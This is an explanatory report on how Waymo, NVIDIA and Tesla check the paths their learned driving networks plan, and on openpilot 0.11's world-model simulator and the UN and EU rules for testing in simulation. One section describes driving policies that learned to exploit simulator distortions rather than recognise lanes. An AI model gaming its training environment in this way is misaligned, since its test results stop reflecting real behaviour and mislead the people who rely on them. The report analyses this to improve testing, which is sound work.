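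Guan and colleagues also warn that a filter can hide a planner's weaknesses, brake abruptly or leave the car stuck. They recommend that researchers report what triggers a filter, how often it intervenes and how it affects progress and comfort. A low collision rate with frequent interventions would show that the car depends heavily on its filter. The survey excludes commercial systems whose developers publish too little technical detail, so it cannot show how much progress robotaxi companies have made internally on such proofs.

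## Waymo, NVIDIA and Tesla: what checks the network's planned path

Robotaxi companies and carmakers publish much less about their safeguards than academic researchers do, but Waymo, NVIDIA and Tesla have published enough to show that their designs differ. Waymo passes each path from its learned driver to a second system, which is partly learned too. NVIDIA runs a conventional driving system alongside the learned one. Tesla relies on neural networks to choose the path and, in the cars it sells, on a human driver who must watch the road.

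The companies disagree about end-to-end driving, in which one network converts raw sensor data into a path or commands. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at the scale it operates, but he gives no figures. Axios points out that strict standards would also favour Waymo commercially, because it has a long head start in testing.

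### Waymo: a learned checker for a learned driver

Waymo's taxis drive at Level 4 with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model with two parts that interpret the scene. One combines camera, lidar and radar data and outputs a list of objects and embeddings, which are strings of numbers that encode learned information people cannot easily read. The other, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes from camera images. A decoder takes both sets of outputs, predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. On the five-level scale in the first section, the network's output is a path.

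Waymo's full model is too big to run in a car, so the company trains smaller models to reproduce its behaviour. A separate validation layer on board then checks the trajectories these models generate. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, describes Waymo's post as an attempt to build trust after a few deadly incidents involving pets.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the layer as a "separate, AI-based safety system" that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, using techniques that include reinforcement learning. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". Waymo does not explain what the car does next. It could take another trajectory from the driver, brake in its lane or pull over.

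Checking a path against physical limits requires different information from checking it against traffic law. A program can tell from the path alone that a turn exceeds the tyres' grip, and reject it. To decide whether the car may pass a school bus, the checker has to identify the bus and detect that it has stopped and that its red lights are flashing. Machine learning helps most with this second kind of check, but a checker that uses it can misread the scene, just as the network it checks can.

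According to Fox News, Waymo's cars also have a backup braking system, a backup steering system with its own controllers and power supplies, and independent power sources for critical systems. This hardware makes them fail-operational, as defined in the first section. It protects against a broken motor or a dead battery, but not against a wrong path, because the backup steering would follow that path as accurately as the main steering.

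### What independence means when both parts are learned

Waymo describes the validation layer as independent without specifying whether it has its own sensors, computer or training data. The 2025 post suggests that the driver and the validation layer share at least some perception. The decoder that generates the trajectories also outputs "signals for trajectory validation", and Waymo says the model's explicit list of objects and road features makes validation possible.

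If the layer depends on that list, it cannot reject a path that would hit a cyclist who is missing from the list. The design may have changed by August 2026, when Waymo described the layer as independent.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let *s* be the share of the driver's dangerous paths that come from a misreading the checker shares, and let *m* be the share of the remaining dangerous paths that the checker misses. The share that gets through is

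*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*

| Shared misreadings, *s* | Other dangerous paths missed, *m* | Dangerous paths that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10.9% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 1% | 1% | 2.0% |

The percentages are illustrative. Making the checker ten times better at everything else hardly helps while it shares a tenth of the driver's mistakes.

Engineers can reduce the overlap by giving the checker a separate way to perceive the road. A checker that read the lidar directly could reject a path into a solid object that the combined perception had missed. The guard built by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues used radar this way to stop a simulated car in front of a painted wall. Separate training data would also help, though two networks trained on recordings from the same fleet will both have few examples of situations the fleet rarely encounters. A separate computer protects against hardware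 faults and crashed programs, but not against two networks making the same mistake.

The same problem affects how Waymo looks for errors after a drive. Another learned system, the Critic, flags poor driving on the road and in simulation. Waymo argues that without it, the driver risks "grading its own homework". But Waymo develops the driver, the simulator and the Critic from the same underlying model. If that model has not learned to recognise a hazard, the Critic may approve a drive in which the car ignored it. People outside the company can spot errors without relying on that model. In Austin, the school district reported Waymo's cars for illegally passing its buses.

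### What Waymo's crashes and recalls reveal about the checker

By August 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles (320 million km) without a human driver. In December 2025, at well over 100 million miles, Waymo reported that, by its own comparison, its cars had less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. An earlier study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found roughly 90% fewer claims for injury and property damage.

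Even a fully independent crash comparison would measure the whole service, including the sensors, the maps, the choice of roads and the staff who assist the cars remotely. Suppose the learned driver proposes a path that would cause a crash once every million miles, and the validation layer stops 90% of those paths. The fleet would have one such crash every 10 million miles. The crash rate would be the same if the driver proposed such a path once every 10 million miles and the layer stopped none. To distinguish these cases, Waymo would have to publish how often the layer rejects a path and what would have happened without the layer. *SafetyNet* measured this in simulation by switching off its fallback layer.

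Some errors have got past both the driver and the checker. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars could drive past stopped school buses, and it has also issued a recall because they could drive into flooded streets. Such a recall is a software update for the whole fleet, which the company reports to the regulator. In its descriptions of the validation layer, Waymo does not explain what the layer did in either situation, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it failed or was never designed to catch the error.

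Passing a stopped school bus breaks a traffic law, and Waymo says the layer checks for such violations. Either the rule was missing or incomplete, or the layer lacked the information to apply it, for example because the perception system had not detected the bus's lights.

A path down a flooded street may break no rule, because the lane is where the map shows it, no solid object blocks it, and the path is straight and slow. Yet water 50 cm deep, which can carry a car away, can look much like harmless water 5 cm deep. Waymo's 2025 post gives a similar example of a vehicle burning beside a physically clear lane, where Waymo relies on the vision-language model to suggest another route. In such scenes the learned driver may be better able than a geometry-based checker to recognise the danger.

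### NVIDIA: two driving systems in one car

NVIDIA sells its driving software, DRIVE AV, to carmakers. The Mercedes-Benz CLA is the first car to use it, as a Level 2 system that can assist the driver from one address to another. According to NVIDIA, an end-to-end network does the core driving while a "parallel classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails. A classical stack is a complete set of driving software with separate stages for perception, planning and control. The driver can also steer along with the system without switching it off.

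NVIDIA's network outputs a path, as Waymo's does. Xinzhou Wu, who heads NVIDIA's automotive division, called it "pixel-in, trajectory-out" in The Verge's interview *Even Nvidia’s head of automotive fights with Nvidia for compute* (2026). The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made it sound like direct control when he described it as working from "camera in to actuation out" in his January 2026 keynote, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026).

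The two executives also describe the choice between the stacks differently. Wu says the classical stack checks every trajectory from the network at every frame. The comparison runs on the car's driver-assistance computer and needs no connection to a data centre. Huang says a "policy and safety evaluator" determines how confident the system is in the situation. The network drives when confidence is high, and the classical stack takes over when it is low.

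A car could use both methods, which catch different errors. A check on the path can stop the network when it is wrong but has high confidence. A confidence test can hand over control before the network proposes anything dangerous, but it fails when the network misclassifies an unfamiliar scene as familiar. Huang acknowledged the difficulty on a later drive with Wu, saying of the learned model that "we don't know what it can't do" (Hawkins, 2026, *Nvidia’s head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan*).

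NVIDIA has also not published the rule by which it compares the trajectories. Rejecting every path that differs from the classical one would lose the benefit of the network. For example, the network swings 1.2 m to the left to pass the parked van from the first section, while the classical stack may plan to stop behind it. But if the evaluator always allows a difference of 1.2 m, it also allows a mistaken drift of that size, which takes the example car over its lane line. The classical stack therefore needs to test the network's path against the obstacles and lanes it has detected, without requiring the two paths to match.

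Timing complicates this test. Wu said that a classical stack usually takes several hundred milliseconds to turn sensor data into a trajectory, whereas NVIDIA keeps the network's delay within 100 milliseconds. At 14 m/s (50 km/h), a car covers 1.4 m in 100 milliseconds and 4.2 m in 300. If a child steps into the road, the network could begin to swerve before the classical stack detects the child, which might lead the stack to reject a correct manoeuvre. Checking a path may take less time than planning one, so the actual difference in delay could be smaller.

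### How separate NVIDIA's two stacks are

Wu said that NVIDIA develops the classical stack to established safety standards such as ISO 26262, which lets engineers verify each component. Huang said that the stack took NVIDIA about six or seven years to build and is fully traceable. Verifiability and traceability are advantages over a second end-to-end network. The classical stack also plans by a different method, so it is unlikely to repeat the network's planning mistakes.

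The two stacks are less clearly separate in perception. NVIDIA claims redundancy across sensing, planning and execution. But it notes in its safety report that conventional driving software also uses neural networks to detect objects, and it does not specify whether the two stacks learned from different data. The company's basic sensor set for supervised cars has ten cameras, three radars and no lidar. If both stacks use the same cameras, low sun can blind both, though radar still gives the car a second way to detect a solid object.

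For Level 4, NVIDIA plans to use 14 cameras, seven radars, three lidars and a second computer. Wu said such a car must still be able to reach a safe place and pull over after any single failure. NVIDIA calls the new Mercedes S-Class, which combines the same two kinds of stack, "L4-ready", meaning that its architecture is intended for Level 4.

The classical stack takes over in a situation that was difficult even for the network, which drives better, and it may not be able to finish the manoeuvre. If the network has already steered the car halfway around a parked van, a classical stack that treats the centre line as a hard boundary might stop the car in the path of oncoming traffic. In the CLA the human driver can complete the manoeuvre, but at Level 4 the classical stack has to do it alone.

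There is little public evidence of how well this works. Euro NCAP gave the CLA five stars and named it best performer of 2025. The rating covers crash protection and active safety features such as emergency braking, so it does not measure how often the classical stack overrules the network or how often those overrides are correct. An NVIDIA spokesperson said Huang and Wu's drive to San Francisco had no disengagements, but it was a single trip and the company edited the 22-minute video.

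NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* (2026) presents a 32-billion-parameter version of Alpamayo, the company's open driving model. The model's outputs include trajectories, manoeuvres such as a lane change, and written explanations of its reasoning. NVIDIA suggests using it to train and evaluate smaller models that fit in a car. An explanation might help an engineer investigate an error, but it is a poor basis for a safety check. Wu said that even NVIDIA does not know exactly what the model is doing when it answers a question about its own driving.

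### Tesla: no separate path checker described

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system in customers' cars, uses cameras but no lidar. Hawkins reports that Tesla relies exclusively on end-to-end networks, and Electrek reports that the company has marketed this approach as the core of FSD versions 14 and 15. According to Axios, the end-to-end systems of Tesla and two rivals turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. None of these three sources mentions a separate system that can reject the network's path.

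This does not prove that Tesla's network has direct control as defined in the first section. The steering and braking units may limit the commands they receive, as the power-steering units in openpilot's cars do. Tesla's driving software is not open source, so outsiders cannot read its limits in the code, as they can with the panda's.

Such limits would not prevent many of the errors that regulators have examined. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using FSD had run red lights or driven in the wrong direction. A car that runs a red light at constant speed in a straight line has no lateral acceleration or jerk, so command limits would not stop it. Only the driver or a checker with data on the light's colour could.

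A second NHTSA investigation, opened a year earlier, concerns crashes in sun glare, fog and dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. Even if Tesla added a path checker to its camera-only cars, the checker would have to use cameras too, so the same conditions could impair both it and the network it was checking.

Tesla sought European approval for FSD through the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW. In November 2025 it said that it had to comply with Regulation 171 and needed exemptions for functions the regulation did not then permit, such as hands-off lane changes started by the system. It argued that changing FSD to satisfy every existing rule would make it unsafe and unusable in many situations. EU law allows exemptions for new technology if the manufacturer shows that the technology is at least as safe as the rules require. Neither that exemption nor Regulation 171 requires a path checker.

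The crash figures for FSD are even harder to interpret than Waymo's. Hawkins reports over 8.5 billion miles of driving and incidents with 23 injuries and at least two deaths. The death count is incomplete because it includes only deaths that reporters or investigators have linked to FSD, and human drivers corrected an unknown number of the system's errors. Comparing two deaths in 8.5 billion miles with the US average of about 1.2 per 100 million would therefore wrongly suggest that FSD is about 50 times safer than average driving.

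An NVIDIA executive told Hawkins that the company had compared its system with Tesla's and counted similar numbers of driver takeovers. The counts show little about safety without the routes, the distances and the reason for each takeover.

Another difficulty is that retraining a single network to improve one behaviour can unintentionally change others. Electrek describes FSD's updates as often bringing some regressions along with larger improvements. A separate checker would at least apply the same tests to every version.

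| | Waymo | NVIDIA in the Mercedes CLA | Tesla FSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's output | Path | Path | Steering commands, according to Axios |
| What checks the path | Validation layer, partly learned | Classical driving stack | No separate checker described |
| Checker's own sensors | Not specified | Not specified | Not applicable |
| Checker's own computer | Not specified | Comparison runs on the driver-assistance computer | Not applicable |
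| Checker's own training data | Not specified | Not specified | Not applicable |
| What happens on rejection | Layer blocks the path, next step not specified | Classical stack takes over | Driver has to notice the error and intervene |
| Supervision in the car | None | Driver | Driver |

### When an override does more harm than good

Tesla has a serious argument for not overriding the network. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software, gave the example in October 2025 of a large puddle on a two-lane road. A car can drive through the water or move briefly into the oncoming lane, which is usually dangerous, but here the driver can see that nothing is coming. Engineers would struggle to write a rule that weighs the size of the puddle against the length of clear road, but a network can learn that judgement from human driving.

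A checker with a simple rule against crossing the line would reject the better choice. Engineers can add exceptions for puddles, parked vans and police officers who wave traffic through a red light, but each exception needs its own conditions and can introduce errors. Even Waymo argues that data should determine what is relevant, "rather than brittle human priors", meaning assumptions that engineers build in by hand.

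The learned driver may also have better information than its checker. Waymo's network receives embeddings as well as the list of objects, so it might begin to slow or move aside because of a faint pattern not yet listed as a pedestrian. A checker that receives only the list would have no data to explain the manoeuvre.

A mistaken override can itself cause a crash, and this risk matters more as the network improves. Suppose that once every million miles the network proposes a path that would cause a crash, and the checker blocks 90% of these paths. Suppose the checker also overrides a good path once every 10,000 miles, and one in a thousand of those overrides causes a crash, for example because a following car cannot stop in time.

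| | Crashes prevented per million miles | Crashes caused per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Network as described | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Network ten times better, same checker | 0.09 | 0.1 |

With the better network, the same checker causes slightly more crashes than it prevents. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulation. Their guard helped on unfamiliar routes but lowered the success rate where the network already drove well.

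Crash counts don't measure severity, which also mattered in the Uber case. If the prevented crashes are on average ten times as harmful as the ones caused, the checker in the second row still prevents nine times as much harm as it causes. Engineers can also make the checker less intrusive by having it reject a path only when a collision is nearly certain, or by starting with gentle braking.

A Level 4 car needs a checker more than a supervised car does, because nobody inside it is ready to correct an error. If a network made one dangerous error every 10 million miles, an owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter one about every 800 years, but a driverless fleet that covers 5 million miles a week would have one every two weeks. Thirumalai probably has this difference in mind when he says that pure end-to-end driving does not meet Waymo's standard at its scale.

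A developer who wants to remove the checker must also know how rare the network's dangerous errors are. By the rule used for the early road trials, about 30 million miles without such an error would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 10 million miles. The count would have to restart after each update, as Mobileye argued about planning software. Tesla's customers could drive 30 million miles quickly, but they supervise the car, so someone would have to work out what it would have done without each intervention.

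A driverless car also needs a fallback that works wherever the car rejects a planned path. If a Level 4 car rejects a path in the middle of a junction, it has to find another path out, because it can't leave the situation to a driver as a Level 2 car can. Hawkins reports that Waymo's robotaxis blocked intersections in San Francisco during a blackout, though he does not link this to the validation layer.

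## Testing in simulation before the road: openpilot 0.11 and the UN and EU rules

Dangerous situations are rare in traffic, so testing how a network and its safeguards handle them takes a very long time on the road alone. In a simulator, a developer can make a lorry cut in a thousand times at slightly different speeds and distances without endangering anyone. How much these tests prove depends on how closely the simulated car, cameras and traffic resemble real ones.

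### Why a recording cannot test a controller

The simplest virtual test feeds the network a recorded drive and compares its commands with the human driver's. Engineers call this open-loop testing because the network's commands don't affect its later input.

If a network turns the steering wheel half a degree too far to the left while the example car travels at 30 m/s, the formula in the first section gives a curvature error of 0.0002 per metre, which produces an unwanted lateral acceleration of 0.18 m/s². In a recording, the error stays at half a degree and looks negligible, because the next image still comes from a car that a human kept in the middle of the lane. On a real road, the car would cross its lane line after about three seconds unless the network corrected the drift, and a recording cannot be used to test whether the network would do so.

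Uber's rerun of its new software on the sensor data from the Tempe crash had the same limitation. It showed when the software would have begun to brake, but the data after that point still came from a car that had not slowed down for the woman.

In closed-loop simulation, the network's commands move a virtual car, and the next image shows the road from the car's new position. Other road users can react too. In an example from Waymo, a vehicle suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway. If Waymo's car brakes or swerves in the simulator, the surrounding traffic responds, which it would not do in a replay.

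Recordings are still useful for questions that do not depend on the car's own actions, such as whether a network detects a cyclist in a particular image.

### Three ways to make the next image

| Kind of simulator | How it produces the next image | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built, such as CARLA or MetaDrive | Draws a virtual world that programmers designed | Scenes and traffic are simpler than real ones |
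| Reprojection, such as MIT's VISTA | Redraws a recorded image from a slightly different position | Distortions grow as the car leaves the recorded path |
| World model | A neural network generates the image from earlier images and the car's motion | The network may generate something plausible but wrong |

comma's older simulator used reprojection, as VISTA does, and filled in areas that the original camera could not see. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe several problems with this method. It treats the scene as static, so a driver in the next lane does not react when the virtual car swerves towards them. It also cannot recalculate how light reflects from a new angle, which causes obvious errors at night.

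To limit the distortions, comma typically kept the virtual car within 4 m of the recorded one. That is more than the width of a lane, but it leaves little room for changes in speed. If the human driver held a constant speed and the network braked at 2 m/s², the two cars would be 4 m apart after two seconds. comma therefore had few ways to show its network how to slow down or accelerate to a suitable speed, and its earlier models did not reliably choose a reasonable speed on motorways.

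### The world model behind openpilot 0.11

comma first described a learned driving simulator in 2016. In openpilot 0.10, a world model calculated the correct driving for the network to imitate, but the images still came from reprojection. In version 0.11 the world model produces both. The company believes that this makes it the first robotics agent shipped to users after training entirely in a learned simulation.

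The model has two billion parameters and learned from 2.5 million minutes of driving video, nearly five years of non-stop driving. A separate network compresses the images before the model processes them. According to *openpilot 0.11*, one graphics processor generates 12.2 frames a second. Each second of simulated driving uses five frames, so one processor can simulate about 2.4 seconds of driving every second.

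Each frame contains a wide and a narrow view of 128 by 256 pixels. If a camera view is 40 degrees wide, one pixel covers about 27 cm at 100 m, so a pedestrian is only two pixels across. A network can learn to stay in its lane or follow a car from images this coarse, but they are less suitable for testing whether it can spot a small hazard far away.

The driving policy is a much smaller network. It trains on short simulated drives in a repeating cycle, which Goff and colleagues describe in their 2025 paper:

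1. The policy receives the last two seconds of camera data and outputs a curvature and an acceleration.
2. A vehicle model calculates where those commands would take the car.
3. The world model generates the images from that position.
4. The world model also predicts the path that a human would take from there, which gives the correct command for the policy to learn.
5. After several seconds of simulated driving, a training program adjusts the policy to bring its commands closer to the correct ones.

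Many such drives run in parallel. Because the policy's own commands move the car, its mistakes put the car in positions from which it has to recover, and the policy receives the correct command for each position. Recordings alone rarely provide such examples, as NVIDIA found in its first project. comma calls the method "near on-policy" because each drive uses the latest saved version of the policy, which may be slightly older than the one being updated.

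### How the simulator knows the way back

A world model trained only on human driving also lacks examples of recovery. To solve this, comma gives its model one second of the recorded drive from several seconds later, which shows where the car should end up, so the model can calculate a path back there. The policy never receives these future images.

In the companion post *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) push the virtual car half a metre to the left and compare world models with and without the future images. They call the future images essential because without them the model does not steer the car back from a bad position.

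The same method makes this simulator less suitable for testing whether a policy would crash. The future images normally come from a drive that a human completed safely, and the generated images have to lead up to them. In one of comma's examples, a traffic light turns green because it is green in the recorded future. If a policy drove towards a stationary car, the world model would probably tend to generate images in which the policy's car avoids it.

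### Noise in the steering, delay and brakes

Real cars do not carry out commands exactly, and openpilot runs on many car models. During training, comma therefore adds random errors to the simulated car's response and to what the policy observes.

For steering, the errors affect the delay before the car responds, the lateral acceleration and the steering itself. comma also varies the mismatch between the actual delay and the delay the software tries to compensate for. For speed control, it varies the delay, the same kind of mismatch, the car's pitch and the response to the accelerator and brakes.

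At 30 m/s, a car travels 6 m during a 0.2-second delay. A policy trained only on a simulated car that responds instantly may steer further before its first correction takes effect, then have to correct in the opposite direction. A policy trained with many different delays can learn to make gentler corrections.

This noise covers only the kinds of error that comma chose to include. If tyre grip does not vary in the simulation, for example, the policy is not trained on a car that slides. The firmware limits on openpilot's commands apply whatever the policy has learned.

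### What the 2025 tests found

Goff and colleagues compared three policies. One trained only on recorded driving, one in the reprojection simulator and one in an earlier world model with 500 million parameters. They then tested all three in MetaDrive, a hand-built simulator that none of the policies had trained in. The virtual car started slightly out of position and had to settle into its lane or complete a lane change.

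| | Recordings only | Reprojection | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled into its lane (24 tests) | 5 | 24 | 24 |
| Completed a lane change (20 tests) | 8 | 20 | 19 |
| Average trajectory error on recordings | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The policy with the smallest error on recordings drove by far the worst in closed loop. A developer who relied on the replay test would have chosen it over the two that passed nearly everything. Bewley and colleagues saw the same kind of reversal in 2018 with a policy that always drove straight.

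The tests give little reason to prefer the world model over reprojection, because a difference of one lane change could easily be chance. Even 24 successes out of 24 would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 12%, and that assumes the tests were a random sample of road situations, which they were not. comma's stronger reason for switching is that a world model can simulate larger changes of speed and improves with more data and computing power.

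Both simulator-trained policies also drove on public roads. Over about two months, comma collected data from 500 openpilot users.

| | Reprojection | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 47,047 | 40,026 |
| Share of driving time with openpilot engaged | 27.6% | 29.9% |
| Share of distance with openpilot engaged | 48.1% | 52.5% |

The policies controlled only the steering. A conventional adaptive cruise control set the speed, using radar and detection of the car ahead. Openpilot was engaged for a much larger share of the distance than of the time, so the average speed with it engaged must have been about two and a half times the average without it. The data therefore come mainly from faster roads, where steering is usually simpler than in a city.

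The shares show that drivers found both policies useful enough to leave on. They don't measure safety, because drivers choose when to engage the system and they correct its mistakes. The world model's slightly higher figures could also be due to different trips.

### When the simulated car moves less than it should

A simulator is useful for closed-loop work only if its images match the car's commanded position. To test this, Goff and colleagues commanded a smooth sideways movement of half a metre over 25 frames (five seconds) in each of 1,500 simulated drives. A separate network estimated the car's movement from the generated images. On average, the estimated movement was in the right direction but less than half a metre.

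An error of this kind can affect both training and testing. Suppose, for illustration, that the images show a deviation of 0.4 m when the car has moved 0.5 m. During training, the policy would learn to correct for 0.5 m when it sees 0.4 m, so on the road it would steer back slightly too hard. In a test based on the images, a car that drifted out of its lane would appear to have drifted less than it did.

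The network that measured the movement also makes errors. On real video, its estimates of sideways speed were off by about 0.04 m/s on average. If an error of that size were always in the same direction, the measured movement would be off by 0.2 m after five seconds. Averaging 1,500 drives reduces random errors but would not remove a consistent one.

For openpilot 0.11, comma used a larger model and classifier-free guidance. The model makes one prediction using information such as the car's motion and another without it, then exaggerates the difference between the two. comma reports that the generated images follow the commanded movement significantly better as a result. The release post shows example drives in which the car deviates by one metre, but it gives no tolerance that the simulator had to meet.

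### How policies learned to exploit the simulator

The reprojection simulator's more serious fault was that a policy could use the distortions to steer back towards the human driver's path without learning to recognise the lane. NVIDIA had found the same fault in its own simulator in 2019.

comma's remedy was to limit how much information could pass from the part of the network that processes images to the part that chooses commands. It added random noise to the signals between them during training. The information that one noisy signal can carry, in bits, is at most

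½ × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

where *S* is the power of the signal and *N* the power of the noise. If the signal is three times as strong as the noise, each one carries one bit, so 700 such signals carry 700 bits.

The limit comma chose is about 700 bits. An uncompressed colour image of 128 by 256 pixels takes up about 786,000 bits, over a thousand times as much. The network has to use its 700 bits for whatever helps most with driving, such as the shape of the road, and has little room left for subtle distortions. It may still encode some of them, because a distortion that reveals the car's position to within a few centimetres needs only a few bits.

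The limit also restricted how much useful detail the policy could use. comma expects the world model to make the limit unnecessary. It argues that a policy will not learn to exploit flaws in the simulator as long as the policy is smaller than the simulator, and that more data and computation can make the simulator more realistic.

That argument is plausible but unproven. A small network cannot learn every detail of a large simulator, but it could exploit a single reliable flaw. For example, if the generated road blurred slightly whenever the car left its intended path, even a very small network could learn to detect the blur. NVIDIA's test, which used recordings from the left and right sides of the same lane, could be adapted to check for this.

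### When the same simulator trains and tests the policy

An unrealistic situation in a simulator may do little harm during training if the policy also learns from many realistic ones. But developers use simulator tests to predict how the car will behave on the road, and an unrealistic situation can make that prediction wrong.

If the same simulator is used for training and testing, a policy can pass the test by exploiting a flaw it learned to exploit in training, as NVIDIA's networks did. Testing in new scenes does not solve this if they contain the same flaw.

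| Where the developer tests the policy | Error the test can reveal | Error it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| New scenes in the training simulator | The policy has memorised particular scenes | The policy relies on a flaw in the simulator |
| A different simulator | The policy relies on a flaw in the first simulator | Both simulators make the same wrong assumption |
| A test track | The simulated brakes, tyres or sensors are wrong | Real traffic behaves in ways the test did not include |

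comma's MetaDrive tests belong in the second row, which makes them more informative than another run in the training simulators would have been. They still covered only steering and simple scenes.

Running more tests does not correct a simulator's mistakes. Suppose a policy fails on 1% of the cut-ins in a simulator. On the road, 5% of cut-ins involve behaviour that the simulator never produces, and the policy fails on half of those. Its real failure rate is then about 3.5%. A million more simulated cut-ins would only make the 1% estimate more precise.

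This matters for Waymo, which reports tens of billions of miles in simulation. It uses closed-loop simulation to test its driver and to improve it, including through reinforcement learning. Its Critic also checks the results, but it shares an underlying model with the driver and the simulator. This testing did not prevent the school-bus violations. Either the simulated drives did not include the relevant situations, or nobody recognised the failures in them.

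NVIDIA also promotes closed-loop training. It proposes using Alpamayo both to train and to evaluate smaller models, which carries a similar risk. If Alpamayo gets a situation wrong, a smaller model may learn the wrong response from it, and the evaluation may then count that response as correct.

### From a nightly build to a release

Volunteers drive with a new driving model before comma releases it to all users. On 19 January 2026, the company added the model trained in the world model to openpilot's nightly build, a development version that users can choose to install. It later included the model in the 0.11 release.

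According to the release post, drivers used Experimental mode, in which the network controls the speed, more often with 0.11 than with any earlier version. The post also describes a test in which the simulated car started at different speeds on an empty motorway and had to settle at a suitable one. The new model did this more confidently than its predecessors, and comma noticed that it reacted better around parked cars.

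These are reasonable signs that people like the new model. But people who install a development version are likely to be enthusiasts, who may tolerate more mistakes than ordinary drivers. The post gives no takeover rate and no safety threshold that the model had to pass before release.

The phrase "entirely in a learned simulation" also needs a qualification. In the 2025 design, comma trained the image-processing part of the policy on recorded driving, then froze it and trained the rest in simulation. The 0.11 post describes a similar division, in which the policy learned how to act in the simulator but learned much of how to interpret images from recordings.

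### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

comma can decide for itself when a model is ready. Under the UN's new regulation, a manufacturer of driverless cars would have to convince an approval authority, and simulation would be only part of the evidence.

On 24 June 2026, governments adopted the regulation, which is number 185 according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, but not driver-assistance systems such as openpilot.

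The UN rules have two versions with the same requirements because countries belong to different international agreements. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, all in favor, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under that agreement, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada were among 13 countries that adopted the rules under a 1998 agreement, which does not include this mutual recognition.

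Adoption does not immediately change US law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country in the 1998 agreement should begin its own process to adopt all or part of the rules, and must explain why if it decides it cannot.

Reports differ on when the regulation takes effect. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) puts the date about a month after the vote. The secretary of the UN working group responsible told the news agency AFP that the regulation would take effect in January 2027. January is more likely for the version under the 1958 agreement, since the recent amendments to Regulation 171 became binding six months after the UN notified governments. On that timetable, the regulation is adopted but not yet in force in October 2026.

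Regulation 185 requires an automated driving system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The manufacturer must show this in a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. The main kinds of evidence complement one another:

- **Audits** examine how the manufacturer manages safety, from development until the vehicle goes out of service.
- **Virtual tests** can cover many variations of a situation, but only as accurately as the simulator allows.
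- **Track tests** use the real car, with its real brakes and sensors, in a limited number of staged situations.
- **Road trials** expose the car to real traffic, though they may include few dangerous events.
- **Monitoring** after the vehicle goes on sale can reveal problems that all the earlier tests missed.

Some reliance on simulation is unavoidable. Suppose a cut-in has five variables, such as the speeds of the two vehicles and the gap between them, and an engineer wants to test ten values of each. At five minutes per test, running all 100,000 combinations on a track would take nearly a year of nonstop testing.

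The regulation has fewer fixed pass marks than Regulation 171 does for steering. Japan's representative told other governments that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This suits a system that must handle countless situations, but it leaves more to the assessors' judgement. A draft guidance document from May 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), includes advice on judging simulators but adds no obligations.

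### How the EU decides whether to trust a simulator

The EU has had detailed rules on simulation testing since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* applies to fully automated vehicles that operate in a defined area, on a fixed route or as automated parking systems. EU law originally limited each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, from March 2026, was a step towards allowing unlimited numbers of vehicles with automated parking at up to 30 km/h. It left the rules on simulation unchanged.

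The 2022 regulation requires a credibility assessment of whether a simulator is good enough for a particular purpose. A simulator might reproduce braking on a dry road accurately but not the effect of low sun on a camera. The assessment therefore defines the range of conditions in which a manufacturer may use the simulator's results.

The manufacturer must first state what the simulator is for, what it leaves out and how closely it has to match reality. The manufacturer chooses the error tolerance and must justify it for the purpose of the test, as the regulation sets no general limit. The manufacturer then compares simulated and real results, using measures such as the car's position and speed, the rate at which it detects objects or when it starts to brake.

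The comparison must cover as much of the intended range as possible, not just a few convenient situations. Engineers must also find out which inputs affect the results most, for example by changing tyre grip slightly and rerunning the test. If the remaining uncertainty is large, the manufacturer must add a safety margin.

The manufacturer must also keep every version of the simulator that produced evidence for approval, and be able to trace each result to the version and settings used. It must document the training of the people who use the simulator. The approval authority reviews all this and may carry out its own physical tests.

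The regulation does not exclude learned simulators, but some of its requirements are harder for them to meet. A world model uses random numbers to generate images, so two runs with the same commands can differ. Under the EU rules, the manufacturer must measure this variation and be able to repeat a run exactly, which it could do by storing the random numbers. It must also search for combinations of inputs that produce unrealistic behaviour. A conventional vehicle model may have a few dozen inputs, such as mass and tyre grip, whereas the inputs to a world model include every possible sequence of images.

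comma's half-metre test shows what part of such an assessment might look like, because it compares a commanded movement with the one the simulator produced. It would not be sufficient on its own. comma set no tolerance in advance, and it measured generated images instead of comparing the simulation with a real car making the same movement.

openpilot does not fall under the EU regulation, which covers only fully automated vehicles. But carmakers face similar rules for driver assistance. The text of UN Regulation 171 on EUR-Lex contains its own annex on the credibility of simulators.

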